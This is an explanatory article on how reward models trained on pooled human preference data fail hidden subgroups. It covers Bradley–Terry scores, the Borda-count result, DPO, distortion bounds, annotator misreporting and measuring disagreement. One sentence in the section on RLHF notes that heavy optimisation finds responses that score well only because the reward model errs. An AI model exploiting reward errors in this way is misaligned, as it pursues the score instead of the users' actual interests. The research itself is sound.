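# Hidden subgroups in human preference data and how they make reward models fail

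## Reward models, preference data and hidden subgroups

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a language model's response and gives the response a numerical score for quality. It learns from preference data, which records the choices of people, called annotators, who each saw a prompt with two or more responses and picked the best one. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, so errors in the reward model can end up in the chatbot.

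Preference data come from many people, who judge responses to many kinds of prompt under instructions that vary from project to project. A hidden subgroup is an unlabelled part of the data that differs from the rest in a way that affects the model. A reward model can have respectable average accuracy and still be wrong about most of one subgroup, and without labels people are unlikely to notice.

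### From comparisons to scores

In the simplest set-up, an annotator types a message, sees two responses and clicks the better one. Some projects show more responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Ranking K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example of a single pair. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response.

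The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The assumption is that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

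loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

If the preferred response scores three points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores three points lower, the loss is about 3.05, so training adjusts the scores most where the model is confidently wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

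The formula includes the prompt and the two responses, but not who chose between them, when, or under what instructions. As Liu and colleagues point out, this amounts to assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. They prove that when hidden context is present, the fitted scores rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

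### How the scores train a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Pushed too far, this finds responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point and maximise the average of

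r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the language model being trained, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL measures how far π's output probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Solving that for r gives

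r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Subtracting one response's score from another's cancels the extra term, so one can put the log ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The loss is still based on the assumption of one shared preference, so switching from RLHF to DPO doesn't solve the problem of hidden subgroups.

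### Three datasets

Much of the research on this problem uses three public collections of preference data.

HH-RLHF is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness part, they asked the model for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so the response they did not choose counts as the better one. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, notes that helpfulness annotators had to weigh quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy, while harmlessness annotators got no guidelines on what harm meant.

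*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to the rater's answers to a survey about their background and values. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. They chose their own topics, some neutral and some deliberately controversial. On the first turn, they used a slider to rate up to four responses, drawn from a pool of 21 language models. On later turns, they saw two responses from the model they had rated highest. All participants spoke English, and the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

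Meta's Community Alignment is the largest of these datasets. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues observed that language models tend to give similar answers, so annotators with unusual values often have no response that reflects them. Across 21 models, 60–80% of sets of four responses contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards survival values (the World Values Survey literature's term for an emphasis on economic and physical security). For the new dataset, they prompted one model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values", and annotators in five countries picked one of four.

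| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Responses per turn | 2 | up to 4, then 2 | 4 |
| Source of responses | versions of Anthropic's own model | 21 models | one model |
| Labels for splitting the data | helpfulness or harmlessness | annotator identifier, survey answers, conversation type, response model | annotator identifier, demographics, language |

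What each dataset can be used for depends on the information in the bottom row. HH-RLHF has no annotator identifiers, so nobody can use it to check whether a reward model fails particular people. Community Alignment has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM. For 2,582 of the prompts in Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged the same responses.

### Where hidden subgroups come from

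The general problem is called hidden stratification, a term from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use it for data with unrecognised subsets of cases that affect how a model trains or performs. For example, a "lung cancer" label covers both solid and subsolid tumours. If the test set also lacks the finer labels, its results can be falsely reassuring, because the larger subsets dominate the average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a chest X-ray model that performed much worse on the untreated patients who most needed it. Preference labels are coarser still, since they record only that one response was preferred to another.

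At least five things can divide preference data into subgroups:

- Annotators differ. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 PRISM models by region, one model fell seven places in Asia and another rose seven in Africa. Some of that is probably chance, as random samples of 100 people also gave noisy rankings.
- Prompts differ in topic and language. On LMArena, a website where users vote between models, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular on non-English prompts than Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall.
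- Labelling instructions differ, as in the two parts of HH-RLHF.
- Different models write the responses, each in a recognisable style. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on PRISM and found that they favoured the output of generally popular models. Comparisons in which an annotator went against that pattern form a subgroup with high error.
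- Recruitment happens in batches. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues saw reward models do much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a second recruitment wave. Because the two overlap almost completely, it's hard to say whether education or the wave is responsible.

Each comparison belongs to several of these subgroups at once, so an error that seems related to a group of people may instead be related to the prompts they write.

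### Two ways to fail a subgroup

A reward model may do badly on a subgroup that wants the same thing as everyone else. For example, annotators in any country would presumably prefer an answer that correctly names South Africa's president, but a reward model trained on few Hindi prompts might rank right and wrong answers less reliably in Hindi. Better data or training could fix this lack of skill, in principle without making the model worse for other groups.

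The problem is different when subgroups want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on customers' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot. In an example from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, and neither group is better informed.

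A reward model that gives each response a single score must rank one of two responses to the same prompt higher or score them equally. If one subgroup prefers A and the other prefers B, the model gets the order wrong for at least one of them. Leaving ties aside, its agreement rates with the two subgroups on such pairs add up to 100%, so it can agree more with one only by agreeing less with the other. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change this. Telling the model who is asking, or deciding whose preference should count, would change the outcome.

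The line between the two cases is less sharp than this suggests. In HH-RLHF, the two sets of instructions conflict, and Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Yet reward models trained on the mixture learned both, and larger ones did better on both at once. This is probably because the prompt reveals the subgroup. A request for help with a bank robbery, for example, is easy to tell from a request for help with a cover letter. A single score is bound to fail only when neither the prompt nor the responses indicate the subgroup.

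*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or a slight difference. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Response length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, respectively, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. This is decent evidence against treating disagreement as noise, though the researchers inferred the causes from the text rather than from annotators' reports. It also doesn't establish that there are stable subgroups, because the same person might prefer the short answer one day and the long one the next. Disagreement points to subgroups only if it would recur when the same people were asked again.

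The same study found that standard reward models gave divided pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, makes the stronger claim that such a model cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. That is mathematically too strong, because a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model would give an evenly split pair a gap of zero. But it would also give a gap of zero to two responses that everyone finds equally good, so even a perfectly fitted model could not distinguish conflict from indifference.

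### Why the average looks normal

Suppose that 90% of the comparisons in a test set come from a majority, and the reward model ranks the responses as the annotator did in 78% of them. The other 10% come from a subgroup on which it manages 35%. The overall agreement rate is

0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 35% = 70.2% + 3.5% = 73.7%.

The failure lowers overall accuracy by 4.3 percentage points compared with a model that is 78% accurate on every subgroup. A model that got every comparison in the subgroup wrong would still score 70.2% overall.

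An accuracy of 35% is worse than chance. Difficulty alone lowers accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so this result suggests a systematic cause. Either the subgroup prefers the opposite of what the majority prefers, or the reward model relies on a spurious correlate (a feature that accompanies the right answer in most of the training data without being a reason for it) that favours the wrong answer in this subgroup.

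None of that is visible in the 73.7% figure, which is about what people in the field expect. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF, and 72.6% of the time for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by new annotators. Bai and colleagues report only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. Recent figures are similar. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, reports that an individual rater matches the panel 74.1% of the time on average and warns that accuracy above 78% on its data probably means a mistake in the test. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on human votes that had a clear winner. The public model scored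 between 57% and 71% depending on the type of prompt, and the proprietary one between 72% and 88%.

So a developer who sees 73.7% can reasonably attribute the missing 26 points to human disagreement, which may explain most of those errors. But a model whose errors are concentrated in one subgroup can produce the same figure as a model whose errors are spread evenly over everyone. Telling the two apart requires subgroup labels and a lot of data. The coding result in *DualEval* is based on 195 comparisons. A subgroup making up a tenth of them would have about 20, and a measured rate of 35% on 20 comparisons has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way.

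## Theory of what one reward model learns from a mixed population

When annotators disagree, a reward model that gives each response one score has to compromise between them. The loss function determines this compromise without anyone designing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues derived what the compromise is, and their result shows which subgroups lose out even with unlimited data and perfect training.

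### A model with an unseen variable

Take one prompt and a pool of possible responses. Write u(a, z) for the utility of response a in hidden context z, meaning how much a person in that context values it. The reward model's input includes a but not z. Given z, people choose without error: they pick a over b whenever u(a, z) is larger than u(b, z), and toss a coin when the two are equal. The data then reflect only an average over contexts:

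p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ · P(u(a, z) = u(b, z)), for a random z.

The variable z can stand for who the annotator is, which instructions they had or the day of the week. It can also stand for carelessness, if it adds a fresh random error to each utility. Lasting disagreement and momentary error therefore enter the formula in the same way, so p(a, b) = 0.6 may mean that 60% of people always prefer a, or that everyone prefers a 60% of the time.

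As the two parts of HH-RLHF showed, z isn't hidden if it can be inferred from the prompt. In their experiments, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, so that the labelling objective couldn't be inferred from the prompt.

### From the loss function to the Borda count

The Borda count takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it as a voting rule in the 18th century. For a response a, it is the average of p(a, b) over all responses b in the pool, or the chance that a random annotator prefers a to a random response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (their Theorem 3.1) that the fitted scores r put responses in exactly this order:

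r(a) > r(b) if and only if Borda(a) > Borda(b).

The proof is short. Where the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which works out as

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c).

The right-hand side adds up how often a actually wins against each response c in the pool. The left-hand side adds up how often it should win according to the scores. The left-hand side increases with r(a) and is the same function for every response, so a response that wins more often overall must have a higher score. Because only the totals have to match, the scores can be wrong about a particular pair as long as errors on other pairs offset the error.

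The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from the pool, and a model that can give each response any score. The second assumption is easy to relax, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a version in which responses that come up more often count for more in the average. They trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, so the result is much older than RLHF. The third assumption is the least realistic. Actual reward models share their parameters across millions of prompts and responses, so a trained model may not reach the scores the theorem predicts.

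Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count equals its percentile in each person's own ranking of the pool, averaged over hidden contexts. A person's favourite out of a hundred responses gets a percentile near the top whether they love it or barely prefer it to the next one. Averaging utilities would preserve how strongly they prefer it.

They checked the theorem in a simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population valued a response at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its mean utility still equalled its number. The fitted scores followed the Borda count rather than mean utility. The response at 0.79, which everyone liked fairly well, had a Borda count of about 0.89, while the one at 0.95, which half the population loved, had about 0.53. The response at 0.79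 therefore ranked higher, despite its lower mean utility.

### A minority with more at stake

The college-aid chatbot shows what this can do to a subgroup. Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from seeing information about the Pell Grant, because it takes up space, and 20% gain 10 units, because they need the money. Showing the information changes mean utility by

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2.

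But only 20% of customers prefer the response with the information. With two responses, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that figure exactly, and the score difference is

ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39.

The reward model ranks the responses in the wrong order if the goal is mean utility. Raising the minority's gain from 10 to 1,000 would not change the ranking, because the recorded choices would be the same.

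Training the chatbot on these scores can make matters worse. Suppose it starts out mentioning the grant half the time. According to the formula for the best solution under the KL penalty, training with τ = 1 reduces this to 20%, the same as the share of customers who want the information. Weaker penalties reduce it further, to 6% with τ = 0.5 and 0.4% with τ = 0.25.

It helps a little if people choose noisily. If each customer follows their own Bradley–Terry model, someone who loses 1 unit from the informative response still picks it 27% of the time, and someone who gains 10 picks it practically always. The informative response then wins 42% of comparisons, and the score difference shrinks to −0.34, which still has the wrong sign.

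Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe a starker case with noisy choices in *The Sign Estimator*. Compared with the alternative, a response gives 70% of users 1 more unit of utility and gives the other 30% M units less. The first group picks it 73% of the time, and those choices alone make up 51% of the total, so the reward model scores it higher however large M is. Its mean utility relative to the alternative is −2.3 when M = 10 and −29.3 when M = 100.

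Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for how much each person counts when utilities are linear in some features of the responses and the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted preferences then point in the same direction as a weighted average of everyone's preferences, with each person's weight equal to the average variance of their choices. People who choose decisively have low variance and get less weight. As someone's preferences grow stronger, their weight shrinks in proportion, so their influence levels off instead of falling to zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that training ignores the people who care most.

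### Which responses are in the pool

With two responses, the Borda count is majority rule. A third response can change the result. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A.

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

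The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the model ranks B first. These scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the developer removes C and refits the model, A comes first, because only the direct comparison between A and B is left.

The annotators' preferences are the same in both fits, and C is nobody's favourite. The minority's favourite, B, wins in the first fit because everyone ranks C below B, but only the majority ranks C below A. If A and B are equally common, B wins whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. A developer who chooses which language model writes the candidate responses therefore also influences which group's favourite the reward model scores highest.

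A small change in the pool of responses can reverse the ranking of two of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three responses and two equally large user types whose choices are noisy. The first type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. The second response always has the highest mean utility, but the first overtakes it in the Borda ranking when the third response's share of the pool rises from 2% to 4%.

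To see whether real opinions are distributed like this, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different groups valued each answer. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. One question asked how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle, on a scale from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). With uniform sampling, the Borda winner was C, which was no political group's first choice, while D had the highest average utility. This is reasonable evidence that the problem extends beyond invented numbers, but survey answers are not chatbot responses, and the utilities are estimates from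 a model of choice.

Language models make the pool especially arbitrary because they often write the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that each near-copy counts as another opponent. Twenty paraphrases of C would have much the same effect as sampling C twenty times as often. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to find and merge.

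The Borda count also tends to favour responses that nobody minds. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest mean utility, but medium ones win the Borda count. That may be a sensible compromise if a developer has to pick one length for everyone, but it's a worse outcome for the two thirds of users who had a strong preference.

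### When the ranking matches the mean

Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. A person's utility for a response is the mean utility of that response plus the person's deviation from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that if these deviations are independent between responses and all follow the same distribution, then under a mild technical condition the fitted scores rank responses by mean utility. This is because the chance of one response beating another then depends only on the gap between their means. A response with a higher mean therefore has a better chance of beating any given alternative, which gives it a higher Borda count.

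This describes careless clicking well but subgroups poorly. In the college-aid example, deviations are large for the response about the grant and small or absent for the other, so they don't follow the same distribution. They are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who likes one reply that affirms their faith will probably like the next one.

Aouad and colleagues drop the independence assumption and assume only that deviations are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who values a response more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. Under that assumption, the majority prefers whichever response in a pair has the higher mean utility. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can still get the order wrong, so they replace its loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks the pair as the annotator did and ignores the size of the reward difference.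 With simulated users based on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. A minority with much more at stake than the majority violates the symmetry assumption, so the theorem does not cover the college-aid case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone (Theorem 3.4). Two example populations are enough to prove it. In both, everyone values response a at 0. In the first, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, so b has a mean of 1. In the second, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. Annotators in both populations split evenly between a and b. An algorithm that gets the same data must return the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of the two populations.

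Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of choice, noise in people's choices doesn't solve this problem, even though people who care more choose more consistently. One of their arguments starts with any population and adds people who are indifferent between all responses. If the original members become a tenth of the population and their utilities become ten times as large, the mean stays the same, but nine comparisons in ten are now coin tosses. Repeating this with larger and larger factors makes the signal arbitrarily weak, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every population with the same mean.

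A similar difficulty arises even with only one annotator. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers a case where one language model responds better to one prompt and a second model responds better to another. Comparing the responses prompt by prompt doesn't show which model is better overall, because that depends on which prompt matters more to the person. The paper proposes asking people how much better a response is, as well as which one they prefer.

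### What DPO learns from mixed user types

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO leads to the same ranking. With enough data, the log ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) orders the responses by Borda count. The probability of the response with the highest Borda count therefore grows by the largest factor, although another response may remain more probable if it started out much more probable.

For one person, the chance of choosing one response over another is σ of the difference in their utilities, which DPO replaces with a difference in log ratios. For a mixed population, the chance is the average of σ over the user types' utility differences. DPO's derivation wrongly treats this as σ of the average difference, which can be a very different number. In the noisy version of the college-aid example, the average difference is 1.2 and σ(1.2) is 77%, but the real share of choices is 42%. A language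 model that had learned the true average would therefore fit the data badly, and training would move it away from that average.

Shirali and colleagues also found a way to recover the average, provided that someone from each user type judges every pair. Suppose there are n equally common types, and keep only the pairs on which all of them agree. The chance that all prefer y₂ is the product of the individual chances, and likewise for y₁. Dividing one product by the other gives

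P(all prefer y₂) / P(all prefer y₁) = exp(sum of the utility differences) = exp(n × average difference).

So the unanimous judgements contain exactly the information that the mixed ones lack, and a modified DPO loss can extract it. However, this loss discards every comparison with any disagreement. With more than three user types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the average must do the same.

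They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on HH-RLHF pairs relabeled by three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. Trained on anonymous mixed labels, the reward model agreed with the true average in 89.6% of test cases and the DPO model in 67.4%. Training on unanimous labels raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. Ignoring the user types therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, far less than the constructed examples allow. But real subgroups may disagree about more than length, and the simulated types were all the same size.

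### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives bounds on how much mean utility a method can lose. It defines distortion as the mean utility of the best possible outcome divided by the mean utility of the outcome the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the best possible mean utility. In the paper's model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably people pick the option they value more.

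If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when the number of possible responses is large. For the Borda count, and so for RLHF without a KL penalty, the distortion is at most D².

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper bound for the Borda count (D²) |
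| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees are better when people choose less reliably. People who hardly care choose almost at random, and their choices cancel out over many people, while people who care a lot choose more consistently. Noisy choices therefore contain some information about how strongly people care. As choices become perfectly consistent, this information disappears and the bound for the Borda count grows without limit. This fits the classical theory of voting, in which choices contain no noise. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion in that setting without further assumptions about utilities. With many voters, the best randomized rule is to ignore the votes and pick a winner uniformly at random.

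The KL penalty makes the guarantee for RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a pool in which one response, c, appears in nearly all comparisons, but the language model being trained almost never writes it. The scores for the other two responses, a and b, then depend mainly on how each does against c. Few comparisons pit a against b directly, so ranking that pair wrongly adds little to the reward model's training loss. But the KL penalty keeps the language model from moving to c, so training can realistically only shift probability between a and b. In this construction, distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, distortion can be unlimited. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the pool matches what the language model writes, which would be a natural goal for a developer.

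Nash learning from human feedback does better. It drops the scores and trains the language model so that its responses win at least half of their comparisons with those of any rival model within the same KL limit. Its distortion never exceeds D, even with the penalty, so no method can have a better worst case.

These bounds apply to mean utility across all users, so they offer little protection to a small subgroup. A response that has utility 1 for 95% of users and 0 for the other 5% has a distortion of at most 1.05. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses the sources of the loss for each person and group.

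### Reasons to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the example with A, B and C, B wins even though 60% of people like A best. If a little over a third of that 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 60% and A would come first. With only two responses in the pool, lying wouldn't help anyone.

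*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods designed for diverse annotators also reward dishonesty, including MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-served group. For one such method, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The annotator does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, which gives them more influence over everything else.

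Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method under which annotators can never gain by lying can perform k times worse than the best method, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always obey one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options. They then propose a method that takes the median of the annotators' separately estimated preferences. Under further assumptions, this method leaves annotators almost nothing to gain by lying and sacrifices less performance.

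How much strategic lying matters in practice depends on who the annotators are. To lie strategically, annotators need some knowledge of the other annotators' preferences and a stake in the finished model. Paid crowdworkers mostly have neither, but an organised group of users who give feedback on a public chatbot might have both.

### Whether following the majority is a mistake

A developer could accept all of this and see no problem. Four out of five customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, and a chatbot for everyone arguably should do what most people want. Votes in an election also count equally, however strongly each voter feels.

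One problem with this defence is that the Borda count and majority rule can pick different winners. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which response a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and response c is worth 2 to everyone. Most people prefer a to both b and c, and a has the highest mean utility, at 6 against 2.8 and 2. Yet b wins the Borda count. A developer who wants majority rule would need a different method, such as collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already do this. With enough votes, this method ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is called the Copeland rule.

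The defence also assumes that the annotators are a fair sample. In the college-aid example, the customers who gave feedback were richer than students in general, so even a perfect majority vote among them would not reflect what most students prefer.

The usual argument for averaging utilities is that intensity matters, so a small convenience for four people shouldn't outweigh a college education for the fifth. Shirali and colleagues add a technical argument. Comparisons reveal only differences between one person's utilities, so we can't tell from the data who is worst off, and a rule such as "maximise the utility of the worst-off person" has no definite answer. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem, and the plain average is the one that treats everyone equally.

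But intensity is hard to measure. In the models above, a preference is strong if a person expresses it consistently, and someone with firm views on punctuation may be as consistent as someone who can't afford college. People asked to rate how much they care may exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be quite dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Under a plain average, a small group that felt strongly enough could overrule everyone else.

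The majority's choice is therefore easier to defend in matters of taste, where neither side has much to lose, than where a minority needs something that the majority merely finds tedious. A reward model trained on plain comparisons treats the two cases alike. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, complain that machine-learning systems often settle such questions "implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny". Shirali and colleagues likewise regard the choice of rule as a policy decision, and allow that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight than a plain average would.

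## Whether preference data can reveal hidden subgroups

A developer could measure a reward model's accuracy on each subgroup if the data had subgroup labels. Otherwise, the developer has to look for evidence of the subgroups in the recorded choices, and ordinary preference data may contain none.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare responses A and B once, and 500 pick each response. At least three populations would produce this result:

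- Guessers: everyone finds the choice close and would pick A about half the time.
- Two camps: half of the people firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B.
- Forced choosers: nobody has a preference, but the interface requires an answer, so people click at random.

How a developer should respond depends on which population produced the data. If the annotators were guessing, the developer can safely average over their answers or drop the pair. If they fall into two camps, the developer needs either to give each camp different responses or to decide whose preference counts. If they had no preference but were forced to choose, the developer needs to ask a better question or add a "no preference" button.

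### What anonymous choices can establish

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much of this the data can settle. In their model, each person has a stable type z, which covers values, habits and their reading of the instructions. On a given question, a person's true response is +1 (prefers A), −1 (prefers B) or 0 (no strict preference). Write m(z) for the average response of someone of type z over many askings. Three quantities then describe the population:

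- μ, the mean preference, is the average of m(z) over people.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m(z) over people.
- α is the share of responses that are 0.

When the interface forces a choice, people whose response is 0 toss a fair coin. The chance that a random person picks A is then (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't depend on τ or α. Saravanan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. Every combination that satisfies

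α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fits the same data. For example, if 70% of people pick A, then μ is 0.4, and all of these populations are possible:

| Population | μ | τ | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

If two populations have the same μ, any statistical test for telling them apart is wrong at least half the time on one of them, however large the sample.

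A positive τ is evidence of stable differences between people, but not necessarily of groups with opposite preferences. In the bottom row's population, nobody prefers B, yet τ is above zero because some people care about the choice and others don't.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions reveal τ. Code each answer as +1 for A and −1 for B. Two answers differ with probability (1 − the average of their product)/2. For answers from two different people, the average product is μ². For two answers from the same person, it is the average of m(z)², which equals μ² + τ. Subtracting one rate of disagreement from the other gives

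(disagreement between people) − (disagreement of people with themselves) = τ/2.

| | Picks A when forced | Two people disagree | A person disagrees with their own earlier answer | Declines to choose, if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced choosers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for guessers, so τ = 0, and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for two camps, so τ = 1. Forced choosers also have τ = 0, and only an option to decline separates them from guessers. That option alone can't separate guessers from two camps, so a developer who wants to distinguish all three groups needs both τ and the option to decline.

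Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data. They simulated questions with matching values of μ, each with 512 forced choices and up to 64 repeats. A rule that used only the forced choices picked the right reaction at a rate near chance. The choice was reliable only when the data included both repeats and an option to decline. The simulated annotators follow the model's assumptions exactly, so the test checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about real people.

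One of those assumptions is that a person's two answers are independent once their type is known, which fails when people remember their first answer. If half of the guessers repeat their first answer from memory, their rate of self-disagreement falls from 50% to 25%, and the formula gives τ = 0.5 for a population with no stable preferences. A long gap between the two askings reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which makes τ look too small.

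Asking hundreds of people to repeat every question is impractical, but the rule also holds on average over many questions. If two people answer each of 1,000 questions and one of them answers again later, the 3,000 answers are enough to estimate the average τ to within about 0.09, though not to show which questions account for it. It's important to compare answers from different people directly, because estimating μ from n answers and squaring the estimate makes τ too small by (1 − μ²)/n on average. For an evenly split question with five answers, that error is 0.2.

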